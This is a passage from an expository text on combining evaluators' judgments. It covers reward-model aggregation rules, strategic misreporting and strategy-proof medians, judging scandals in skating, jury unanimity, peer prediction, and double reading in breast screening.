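|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 42% |
| Prefer A to C | 60% | 78% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets each pair wrong but matches each answer's average. For example, A's two actual shares average 60%, as do its two predicted shares. The developer would therefore train the language model to favour B, although 60% of people prefer A.

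The result assumes that the developer knows the true percentage for every pair of answers and can set each answer's reward independently. In practice, developers have only a small sample of comparisons and must use one function to score every possible answer.

Borda's rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic objection that this rewards blandness. Further training can magnify small differences in reward. In the standard formula, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results, where r is the answer's reward and β controls how strongly training favours answers with higher reward. If A and B start out equally likely, B becomes 1.4 times as likely as A when β is 1 and 21 times as likely when β is 10.

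Many developers collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. An answer's average then depends on how many pairs it wins by majority vote, so the reward model ranks answers by Copeland's rule, and A comes first. But this treats a 60% majority as if it were unanimous. If people differ in taste, a narrow majority can determine the whole ranking. If they share a standard but make mistakes, the developer loses the vote margins, which help show which majorities are likely to be wrong.

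**Near-duplicate answers.** Developers usually sample the answers from a language model, which may express one idea in many slightly different ways. Suppose the list includes several versions of A, and people are evenly divided between them.

| Versions of A | Average share who prefer A to an alternative | Same for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 57% | 60% |
| 3 | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | 54% | 52% |

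Four versions of A are enough to put it first, although nobody has changed their mind. Developers can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to find. Halpern and colleagues describe Procaccia and colleagues' proposal to weight each answer by the share of possible answers closer to it than to any other answer on the list. The four versions of A would then together count for about as much as one, and B would be first again. But someone has to decide how to measure the distance between answers, and the remedy doesn't remove the influence of C, which isn't a copy.

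### The cost of imposing conditions

If each answer can have its own reward, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues found this can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that this failure can happen with only one evaluator if the weights are limited in size. Here is a numerical version of their example.

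| | First feature | Second feature | Evaluator's own score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The evaluator gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, so she prefers C to B. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the best-fitting weights are about 1.00 and 0.06, which put B above C. This happens because moving A far above the other two improves the predictions more than getting the small difference between B and C right. Disagreement among several evaluators also limits the weights, so the same thing can happen without an explicit limit.

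Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some simple neural networks. For weighted sums, they can restore it by changing the comparisons so that the differences between the paired answers are all equally large and spread evenly over all directions. Even then, the reward may contradict a consistent majority ranking.

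Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, ask how far the reward must depart from a weighted sum to respect people's preferences. They add a separate correction, called *slack*, to each answer's reward. Suppose three answers have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A weighted sum can rank them only in ascending or descending order. With a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for the middle answer, the rewards are 0, 2.001 and 2, so the middle answer comes first.

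The method finds the smallest total slack that makes the reward agree with every unanimous preference and every majority preference by a chosen margin. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it but keeps every unanimous preference. The total slack then measures how badly the features fit the preferences.

However, each slack is specific to one answer, so it can't help score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed another version that also penalises mistakes the weighted sum makes without slack. On a dataset of real preferences, that weighted sum contradicted 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, so most of the violations remained. The guarantee covers only answers that already have a slack.

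### Alternatives to a single reward

A developer can also choose among answers at random, without scoring them. A *maximal lottery* sets the probabilities so that no single answer or other mixture of answers would beat it on average in pairwise votes. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always chooses it. For the cycle of three specialists, it chooses each nodule a third of the time. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards this kind of lottery.

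With the majorities in Condorcet's example of sixty voters, the lottery chooses *a* 60% of the time, *b* 25% and *c* 15%. This may be a fair way to settle a difference in taste. But if the voters are judging a fact and are right about each pair 60% of the time, *b* has an 84% chance of being the best policy, so it would be a mistake to choose *a* most of the time.

Pairwise choices also don't show how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The total is the same, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off would choose the first. If each person makes only one comparison, the votes split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent between the answers. Two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases, under some assumptions about how preferences vary.

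Developers who record each person's preferences separately have more options for combining them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the behaviour that gives people the most total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. The method assumes that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features, and someone still has to choose the limit on harm.

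## Evaluators with a stake in the outcome

The weights in earlier sections depend on how often evaluators make honest mistakes. An evaluator who cares about the result may instead misreport her judgment to influence it. Suppose five judges honestly score a performance 7.0, 7.2, 7.4, 7.6 and 7.8, so the mean and the median are both 7.4. If the lowest scorer reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 6.0, but the median stays at 7.4.

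She can also manipulate the average more subtly, by reporting 5.0 to bring it to her own 7.0. If the organisers cut her weight from 20% to 10%, she can still get 7.0 by reporting 2.5. If they raise it to 40% because of her excellent record, she only has to report 6.25, which looks like an honest opinion, so her good record makes the manipulation easier to hide.

Suppose all five judges know one another's views and exaggerate their scores on a scale from 0 to 10. Their reports settle at 0, 6, 10, 10 and 10, with an average of 7.2. The lowest scorer wants a lower average and the top three want a higher one, but they are already at the ends of the scale. The second judge gets exactly the 7.2 she wants. The average is still reasonable, but the reports no longer show what the judges think, so any weights calculated from them for next year will be meaningless.

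### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Evaluators can manipulate rankings in the same way. Under Borda's rule, nodule B beat nodule A by 7 points to 6 in the earlier example, although three of the five specialists preferred A. If two of those three move B to last place, A wins by 6 points to 5.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that changing the rule can't remove this problem entirely. Their theorem applies to every rule that picks one winner from the evaluators' rankings without using chance, as long as at least three options can win and evaluators may hold any ranking. Either the rule always picks the same evaluator's favourite, or in some situation an evaluator can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

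The original proofs use Arrow's theorem. A ranks above B if the rule picks A after both are moved to the top of every evaluator's ranking, in the order that evaluator had them. If the rule is strategy-proof, these comparisons produce a ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so one evaluator must be a dictator.

The theorem doesn't show how often evaluators can gain by misreporting, or whether they know enough about the others' rankings to do it. It also doesn't rule out every strategy-proof method. Picking an evaluator at random and following her judgment is strategy-proof, and so is majority voting when there are only two options. The most useful exception is when the options lie along a line and each evaluator prefers results nearer her own view.

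### Why exaggeration doesn't move the median

With an odd number of evaluators, the median is strategy-proof under that condition. If an evaluator whose view is below the median reports a different figure that is also below it, the median doesn't change. If she reports a figure above it, the median either stays the same or moves further from her view. The same argument works in reverse for an evaluator above the median, and an evaluator at the median already has the result she wants.

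The proof doesn't depend on what the others report, so she doesn't have to guess whether they are honest. It also works if some reports count several times, as long as the decision-maker fixes these weights beforehand. According to *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016), no group of evaluators can all gain by misreporting together when the median is used.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified every rule of this kind that asks evaluators only for their favourite result, treats them alike and never picks a result when everyone prefers another. Each such rule adds fixed scores, often called phantom votes, to the evaluators' reports and takes the median of them all. Five judges need four phantoms:

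- Two phantoms at 0 and two at 10 give the ordinary median.
- Four phantoms at 0 give the lowest report.
- Phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8 give 7.2 in the example, the same result that the average reached when everyone exaggerated.

*A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) proves versions of these results for any set of points on a line, including whole-number scales.

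The decision-maker has fewer rules to choose from when evaluators report ranges. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves that only a median rule treats evaluators alike, is efficient and is strategy-proof, and that this rule needs an odd number of evaluators. The rule combines the median lower end with the median upper end. If five specialists estimate a nodule at 5–12, 6–10, 7–9, 8–13 and 9–11 mm, the result is 7–11 mm.

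When evaluators score several components, the decision-maker can take the median of each component separately. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) notes that this remains strategy-proof if evaluators care about the straight-line distance between the result and their own view. But an evaluator may again gain by misreporting if her preferred score on one component depends on the result for another.

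All these results concern what evaluators want, which may differ from what they believe. A judge who thinks a skater deserves 7.0 but wants the skater to win would like the panel's score to be 10, so she reports 10. Using the median limits the effect of her exaggeration, though it doesn't stop her from exaggerating. Her report raises the median from 7.4 to 7.6, whereas it would raise the mean to 8.0.

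### What the median costs when evaluators are honest

The median ignores how far the other reports are from the middle, which wastes information when everyone is honest. A common compromise is the *trimmed mean*, which discards the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. The table compares the three rules for the five judges. The error variances assume honest, independent judges whose errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1.

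| | Error variance if all are honest | Result if the lowest scorer reports 0 | Result if the two lowest report 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.200 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.227 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Median | 0.287 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

If honest judges' errors are normally distributed, the median of five judgments is about as accurate as the mean of three or four. In large panels, Laplace's formula for the variance of a median implies that the median needs about 57% more judges to match the mean. But if large errors are common enough, the median is more accurate than the mean even when no judge has a stake in the outcome.

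The trimmed mean discards less information than the median but protects less well against manipulation. The judge whose honest score is 7.2 can lower the result from 7.40 to 7.33 by reporting 0. Two judges who coordinate can lower it to 5.0 by both reporting 0, because the trimmed mean drops only one of their zeros.

A lottery can also ensure that no judge gains by misreporting her view. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) describes one that Feldman and Wilf published in 2013. Half the time the panel uses the mean, and half the time it uses the report of one judge chosen at random. If one of five judges reports a score 1 point away from her true view, she can move the mean at most 0.2 points towards that view, an average gain of at most 0.1 because the panel uses the mean only half the time. But the panel also has a one in ten chance of adopting her report,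 which is now 1 point from her view. That is an average loss of 0.1, so she loses at least as much as she gains.

The lottery suits some compromises. If three people want 0 and two want 10, the median is 0, and the squared distances from it to their wishes add up to 200. The total is 120 for the mean, which is the lowest possible, and an expected 180 for the lottery. Feldman and Wilf's lottery never has an expected total more than one and a half times the minimum, and no strategy-proof rule has a better guarantee. But if the judges are estimating a fact, using one randomly chosen report wastes the information in the others. With the five honest judges in the table, the lottery's error variance is 0.6, about twice the median's.

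Panels of AI judges can need similar protection even when no judge has a stake, because a judge can malfunction and give every answer a zero or a top score. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) replace the mean with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' sets of scores. They tested 13 models and corrupted up to half of the scores. The geometric median did much better than the mean when the corruption pushed scores in a particular direction, but the mean remained best for ordinary random error.

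The proof that one bad judge can bias the mean without limit assumes that scores are unbounded. On a scale from 0 to 10, one judge in five can move the mean by at most 2 points. The geometric median also does not prevent strategic misreporting. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) proves that when scores have two or more components, an evaluator can misreport to bring the result closer to her view by an arbitrarily large factor, though it describes strong incentives to do so as unlikely in practice.

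### Figure skating judges

Judges in international sport often score athletes from their own countries, so their marks provide a large record of evaluators with a known stake. The economist Eric Zitzewitz looks at how a skater's marks change when one of the judges is a compatriot. Suppose a skater usually gets 5.50, but when a compatriot is on the panel, the compatriot gives 5.70 and the other judges average 5.55. The compatriot's mark suggests favouritism, and the others' higher marks suggest that they may be trading votes. If the others averaged 5.47 instead, they would be offsetting some of the favouritism.

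Zitzewitz found signs that figure skating judges traded votes and that ski jumping judges offset one another's bias, a contrast he explains for general readers in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014). The difference may come from how the sports chose their judges. National federations chose the figure skating judges, and the more biased ones were more likely to reach the Olympics. Ski jumping chose its judges centrally, and the more biased ones were less likely to be selected.

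After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union hid which judge had given which mark. The idea was that a judge has less reason to trade votes if she can't check whether her partner kept the bargain. But Zitzewitz (2014) points out in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* that secrecy also prevents most outsiders from monitoring the judges.

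Zitzewitz compared 16 competitions from before the reform with 23 from the two years after it. According to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, he found that favouritism towards home-country skaters had increased. Because the marks were anonymous, he could measure only the total advantage of having a compatriot on the panel, which includes favouritism and vote trading. The union also changed other parts of the judging system, so secrecy may not have caused the increase. Still, the reform doesn't seem to have solved the problem. He recommended publishing each judge's marks again so that researchers could look for bias.

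Even in ski jumping, the judges don't fully offset one another's bias. Amsterdam Business School's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) reports that having a compatriot on the jury adds at least 0.3 style points, which can change almost 20% of final rankings. It suggests barring judges from scoring their compatriots or using more than five judges. The bar would remove direct favouritism, but two judges could still agree to favour each other's athletes. Discarding extreme marks wouldn't prevent such deals either, and may even encourage them, because a biased judge whose own mark would be discarded needs an ally.

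### Jurors who vote against their own evidence

Evaluators may vote strategically even if they all want the right answer. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows how this can happen when a jury must be unanimous to convict.

In the earlier jury of twelve, each juror's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, and a wrong conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal. The jurors vote without discussing the case, and a single "innocent" vote leads to acquittal. Suppose one juror's evidence points to innocence. Her vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven all vote "guilty". If they vote according to their evidence, eleven pieces then point to guilt and one to innocence, so the odds of guilt are about a million to 1. She should therefore vote "guilty", despite her own evidence.

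But if every juror reasons this way, they will all vote "guilty" regardless of the evidence, and their votes will provide no information. In the model, jurors whose evidence points to guilt end up always voting "guilty", and those whose evidence points to innocence vote "guilty" 57% of the time. At that rate, a juror with evidence of innocence who supposes she is the deciding voter puts the odds of guilt at exactly 10 to 1, so she has no reason to prefer either vote.

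| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Seven votes convict, jurors follow their evidence | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Unanimity, jurors follow their evidence | almost none | 93% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 0.6% | 66% |

Requiring unanimity therefore convicts slightly more innocent people than requiring seven votes, and it acquits far more guilty ones. When conviction takes seven votes, jurors have no reason to vote against their evidence. Enlarging the jury can make unanimity worse, since six strategic jurors would convict 0.5% of innocent defendants and 24 would convict 0.7%.

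Strategic voting also makes the usual weights wrong. An honest "guilty" vote from one of these jurors would multiply the odds of guilt by 4. When jurors vote strategically, a "guilty" vote multiplies the odds by only 1.4, because they often vote "guilty" even when their evidence points to innocence. An "innocent" vote still divides the odds by 4.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) objects that the model leaves out mistrials and discussion. If acquittal also requires unanimity, a juror's vote can matter when the other eleven vote "innocent", and voting "guilty" would then prevent a correct acquittal. Discussion matters even more, because jurors who agree on how bad each mistake is have no reason to hide their evidence from one another. They can count the pieces of evidence pointing each way and all vote for the better verdict. Jurors with different standards may still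 have a reason to mislead the others.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many people cast the equivalent of a vote to convict when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. But the groups' decisions didn't match the theory. One reason could be that unanimity magnifies small differences in behaviour. If each of six jurors votes to convict an innocent defendant 70% of the time, all six do so 12% of the time, compared with 5% if each does so 60% of the time.

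A doctor who orders a biopsy only when all five specialists recommend one gives them a similar reason to vote against their own reading. This is another reason for her to ask them for probabilities and apply her own threshold.

### Advice from biased experts

Earlier, the doctor corrected a specialist's honest bias by subtracting it. This doesn't work if the specialist expects the correction. Suppose the best time for a patient's next scan is equally likely to be any time from 0 to 12 months from now. A specialist who works for the patient's insurer knows the best time but wants the scan one month later than that. If the doctor subtracts one month from the specialist's advice, the specialist can add another month to it.

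In a model that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the doctor has reason to believe such a specialist only when his advice is vague. Here he can credibly say whether the best time is before or after 4 months. The doctor then chooses the middle of that range, 2 or 8 months. If the best time is exactly 4 months, the specialist wants 5, which is equally far from 2 and 8. He prefers 2 if the best time is earlier and 8 if it is later, so he has no reason to lie. His advice reduces the doctor's average squared error from 12 to 4. More precise advice would give him a reason to exaggerate.

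*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn, where the second hears what the first says. In this model, consulting both is always better than consulting one if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never better if they are biased in the same direction.

To see why, suppose the doctor also consults a specialist from a clinic that earns money from scans, and this specialist wants each scan one month earlier than is best. The doctor accepts the time that the insurer's specialist proposes unless the clinic's specialist proposes a time more than two months earlier, in which case she follows the clinic's specialist.

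Suppose the best time is 6 months, but the insurer's specialist wants 7 and the clinic's specialist wants 5. If the insurer's specialist says 6, the clinic's specialist doesn't object, because the doctor would accept only a proposal below 4, which is further from 5 than 6 is. If he says 7, she can propose a time just under 5, which is almost exactly what she wants. He would then end up much further from 7 than if he had told the truth, so the threat of her objection keeps him honest.

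The threat disappears if the best time is very soon, because the clinic's specialist can't propose a time more than 2 months earlier than a claim of 2 months or less. The insurer's specialist can therefore report only that the scan should take place within 2 months, and the doctor chooses 1 month. For later times, the insurer's specialist tells the truth. The average squared error falls from 4 to about 0.06. Krishna and Morgan prove that the experts can't reveal everything in a single exchange like this, but may in a longer debate with rebuttal.

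If the second specialist also worked for the insurer, she would want a late scan too and have little reason to expose his exaggeration. But these results assume that both experts know the right answer exactly and that the doctor knows what each of them wants. If the experts have seen different evidence, the doctor may learn more from two than from one, even if they share the same bias. Two experts with opposite interests may also make a private deal, as skating judges sometimes seem to do.

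### Paying for honest reports without an answer key

The decision-maker can also give evaluators a stake in telling the truth. If she will eventually learn the answer, she can pay them according to a proper scoring rule. If she won't, she can pay each evaluator according to how well their report predicts another evaluator's report. Miller and colleagues introduced this method, called *peer prediction*, in 2005.

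Simply paying evaluators to agree wouldn't work. Suppose one spot in ten is cancer, and two specialists are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the first thinks a spot is cancer, there is only a 38% chance that the second will say so, so a specialist paid for agreement should say "harmless".

Peer prediction corrects for this by turning each verdict into a forecast. If the first specialist says "cancer", the doctor treats it as a forecast that the second has a 38% chance of saying "cancer". If he says "harmless", the forecast is 22%. She then pays him $100 minus $100 times the squared error of the forecast.

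| What the first specialist does | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Thinks the spot is cancer and says so | $76.33 |
| Thinks the spot is cancer but says "harmless" | $73.50 |
| Reports honestly, averaged over all spots | $81.31 |
| Says "harmless" for every spot, and so does the second specialist | $95.33 |

The first three rows assume that the second specialist is honest, and the first earns the most by being honest too. But the last row shows that both can earn more by calling every spot harmless without looking at the scans. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which neither specialist can gain by changing strategy alone and their reports contain no evidence.

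*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) adds that peer prediction requires each evaluator's evidence to help predict the peer's report. Otherwise, an evaluator who gives the same report every time scores at least as well as an honest one. An attempt to elicit honest grades this way failed an internal review.

Later methods reward only the improvement in prediction. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, a participant's reward depends on how much its answer helps someone predict the other participants' answers. If everyone always gives the same answer, that answer is already predictable, so nobody gets a reward. The paper proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher reward. But another equilibrium may give the same reward, such as one where everyone swaps "yes" and "no", because their answers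 still predict one another just as well.

Other methods guarantee more with fewer assumptions. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) credits Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) with the weakest assumptions under which every evaluator is paid more when all are honest than in an uninformative equilibrium. The paper also warns that the people being judged may manipulate what the evaluators see. For example, business owners might put effort into impressing the neighbours who rate their ability.

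Peer prediction rewards information only if it helps predict other evaluators' reports. If specialists can predict one another's reports by glancing at the edge of a spot on a scan, they have little reason to study the rest of the scan. If only one specialist has seen the older scans, that specialist may earn nothing for using them.

Checking verdicts against the truth can restore the incentive to look carefully, and research cited in the same 2025 paper finds that even rare checks can be enough. Suppose half the spots are cancer, and reading a scan properly takes effort that a specialist values at $20 but raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 80%. If the doctor checks one case in ten and pays $700 for each correct verdict on a checked case, careful reading earns the specialist an average of $21 more per scan, just enough to cover the effort.

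## Deciding while the disagreement stands

The doctor may still not know how to weight her specialists, perhaps because their records are too short or because the best weights depend on a guess about shared errors. She can ask for another opinion, follow a cautious rule that she chose beforehand, or look for an action that is best whichever specialist is right. If the specialists agree about the spot but want different things for the patient, she needs a fair way to choose between their values.

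### What another opinion is worth

Suppose the panel's opinions leave a 50% chance of cancer, and a wrong decision in either direction means a loss of 100. Whatever the doctor does now, her expected loss is 50. If she asks one more specialist, who is independent and right 80% of the time, and follows the advice, her expected loss falls to 20. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 30 in other losses, including any from delay.

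| Probability of cancer before asking | Expected loss without the opinion | Expected loss with it | Value of the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 70% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

An opinion is worth paying for only if some answer would change the decision. In the last row, a specialist who said "harmless" would only bring the doctor back to even odds, so the doctor would have no reason to change her decision.

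The doctor may stop too early if she considers only the next opinion. After the first new specialist answers, the probability of cancer is 80% or 20%, so a second opinion has no value by itself. But she could ask a second specialist and then, only if the two disagree, a third. If the specialists are independent and equally reliable, the first two disagree 32% of the time, and the third opinion is then worth 30. This plan lowers her expected loss by another 9.6, to 10.4. It takes an average of 1.32 opinions per patient after the first, so it is worthwhile if each costs less than about 7. Always asking three specialists and following the majority would be no more accurate.

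### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening programmes use much the same plan. Two readers examine each mammogram, and if they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, a third reader or a small group decides, which is called *arbitration*. This adds little work because disagreement is rare. According to *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, the two English readers disagreed about 6.4% of women at their first screening and 2.8% at later ones.

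*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women in England. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the programme recalled 4.08%, fewer than the first reader alone would have recalled. It still detected 627 cancers that only the second reader had noticed, 8.9% of the 7,055 it detected in total. Those 627 tended to be smaller and less aggressive.

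However, a count of detected cancers leaves out any that the arbiters wrongly dismissed. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, looked for those. They followed 45,602 women for 39 months and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate the original readers' decisions again. (One of the two centres arbitrated every recall, even when both readers agreed.)

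| | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| Women without cancer not recalled | 91.3% | 96.5% |

The first row is low because it includes cancers that appeared up to three years later, many of which no reader could have seen. Arbitration prevented about 2,300 needless recalls but dismissed 56 women with cancer. That is worthwhile unless dismissing a woman with cancer is more than about 40 times as bad as a needless recall. The true balance may be better, because further tests might not have found all 56 cancers. But the programme had originally recalled and diagnosed 26 of those women, so a different arbiter can reach a different decision.

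The original disagreement also remains informative after the arbiters have decided. For *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022), Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues studied 487,118 women in Norway, where two readers assess each mammogram and discuss any that either finds suspicious. Among women cleared after discussion, 3.9 in 1,000 developed cancer before the next screening, compared with 1.7 in 1,000 among women whom both readers had cleared without discussion. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest tailoring follow-up to the individual woman. A programme could, for instance, invite women back sooner if they were cleared only after discussion.

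A further opinion helps less if the person giving it knows the earlier ones. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that second readers who could see the first reader's decision seemed to copy some of the decisions to recall women for more tests. The copied decisions looked like agreement, so they bypassed arbitration and more healthy women were recalled.

An arbiter may also miss the same things as one side. When Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with an AI system, the arbiters overruled 93 of its correct recalls. They sometimes had good reason, since in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's position was known, the system had marked the wrong place. But in 24 it had marked only the cancer. After arbitration, one reader paired with the AI system was about as accurate as two human readers, so most of the system's extra detections were lost. The pairing halved the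 number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 4 of the 11 extra cancers that doctors found with AI help had already been through arbitration.

### Cautious rules fixed in advance

If the doctor can't get another opinion but knows which mistake is worse, she can require fewer votes for the safer option. Suppose five specialists are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent.

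| Votes needed for a biopsy | Cancers biopsied | Harmless spots biopsied |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Two | 99.3% | 26.3% |
| One | over 99.9% | 67.2% |

If one spot in ten is cancer, lowering the requirement from three votes to two adds 36 needless biopsies for each extra cancer found. Lowering it from two to one adds 576. Each step towards caution leads to many more needless biopsies per extra cancer than the last, which is easy to overlook if nobody knows how reliable the specialists are.

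She should choose the rule before she sees the votes. If two specialists say cancer and three say harmless, the two-vote rule leads to a biopsy and the majority rule doesn't, so someone who picks the rule afterwards can get either result.

Bank regulators have a rule of this kind for conflicting credit ratings. Each rating corresponds to a *risk weight*. A $100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as $50 million when the bank works out how much capital it must hold, so a higher weight is the more cautious choice. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, an international standard for countries that let banks use outside ratings, gives these instructions:

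- With one rating, the bank uses its risk weight.
- With two ratings that lead to different weights, it uses the higher weight.
- With three or more, it takes the two lowest weights and uses the higher of those two.

If two agencies' ratings lead to weights of 50% and 100%, the bank must use 100%. If a third agency's rating leads to 20% or 50%, the weight falls to 50%. If it leads to 100% or more, the weight stays at 100%. Once the bank has two ratings, an extra one can therefore lower the weight but never raise it.

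Suppose each agency is equally likely to give a borrower a risk weight of 50% or 100%, independently of the others. The bank gets the lower weight 25% of the time with two ratings, 50% with three, 69% with four and 81% with five. The rule is most cautious with two ratings and becomes more lenient as more are added. Fitch Ratings, which sells ratings, points out to banks that using three lets them benefit from the two lowest weights. The Basel Committee forbids banks to "cherry-pick" among ratings and requires them to use their chosen agencies consistently, but a bank can still consider how the number of ratings affects its risk weights when it chooses its agencies.

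A *veto rule* lets a minority block a result. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested one on 14 language models that judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most of the models approved comments too readily, accepting over 96% of the valid ones but rejecting less than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, while rejecting any comment that at least four models objected to caught 30.9%.

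The veto also rejected 4.5% of the valid comments. Only about 7.5% of all comments were invalid, so out of 1,000 comments, the rule would correctly reject about 23 and wrongly reject about 42, which is nearly two thirds of its rejections. The veto is better than accepting every comment only if a bad comment does at least 1.8 times as much harm as the loss of a good one. It also can't catch an error that no judge notices, and all 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments.

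How a rule treats missing verdicts can matter as much as the number of votes it requires. A rule that requires a certain number of approvals in effect counts a missing verdict as an objection, whereas a veto rule ignores it. When Jain and colleagues estimated what share of each model's comments was valid, about 10% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unreadable. With these gaps, the majority vote's estimate was wrong by up to 14.8 percentage points, and repairing most of them cut the largest error to 4.8 points. The veto's accuracy hardly depended on the repairs, and its largest error was 2.8 points.

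However, they needed comments with known answers to find that requiring four objections worked best. Anyone who has such answers can also measure the judges' error rates and correct for them. When Jain and colleagues did this with answers for five models, the error for a sixth averaged 1.2 points. A veto is more useful to someone who has no answers but is sure which mistake is worse, though she has to guess how many objections to require. If the evaluators know the rule, they may also vote strategically, as the jurors did under unanimity.

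### Keeping a range of probabilities

The doctor can treat the specialists' combined opinion as a set of probabilities instead of a single number, an approach Elkin and Pettigrew describe as *imprecise pooling*. One version includes every weighted average of the reports, so the three epidemiologists' 20%, 60% and 70% become the range from 20% to 70%. The other includes only the three reported figures.

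The range of judgments shows whether the choice of weights matters. Suppose the specialists' probabilities of cancer run from 15% to 40%. At the earlier biopsy threshold of 10%, the doctor should order the biopsy whatever weights she gives the specialists, but at the threshold of one in three, the decision depends on the weights.

She may then find a third option. Suppose a needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm, a missed cancer does 2, and an earlier scan does 0.2, plus another 0.6 if the spot is cancer, because of the delay.

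| | Expected loss if the probability is 15% | Expected loss if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy now | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Wait the usual time | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Scan again sooner | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The earlier scan is best at every probability from 15% to 40%, so the doctor can choose it without deciding which specialist to believe.

Ranges also avoid some problems of single numbers. After Daniel and Fang read that the horse won yesterday, the range for today is 40% to 80%, whether the group forms it before or after the news. The version that keeps only the original reports avoids creating a correlation between the coin and the weather in Bill and Sue's case, because it never averages their opinions.

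New evidence can narrow a range. If a test result multiplies the odds by 10, a range of 20% to 70% becomes 71% to 96%. A doctor whose threshold is one in three now has a clear answer, because the whole range is above the threshold.

However, a single extreme report can make the range useless. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an expert who knows how the group will pool and reports an unsupported figure near 0% or 100%, which could stretch the range from 1% to 99%. Leaving out such reports would require a judgment about who deserves weight, which using a range was supposed to avoid. They also note that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to score the accuracy of a range, so it is harder to judge a panel's ranges from past results.

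The right answer can also lie outside the range of the evaluators' estimates. In the earlier example, two specialists with separate evidence each reported 80%, but the correct combined figure was 94%. If the doctor should act only above 91%, she would wrongly decide not to act if she relied on their range, which contains only 80%. Choosing the act that is best across the range protects against weighting the estimates wrongly in an average, but it can still fail when evaluators have separate evidence, because averaging doesn't add that evidence together.

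### Choosing for the worst case

If no act is best across the whole range, the doctor could compare the highest expected loss each act has within the range and choose the act with the lowest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a formal basis in 1989. Without the earlier scan, the highest expected losses in the table are 0.85 for a biopsy and 0.80 for waiting, so she would wait. The rule is attractive because it guarantees that her expected loss won't exceed 0.80 if the true probability is in the range.

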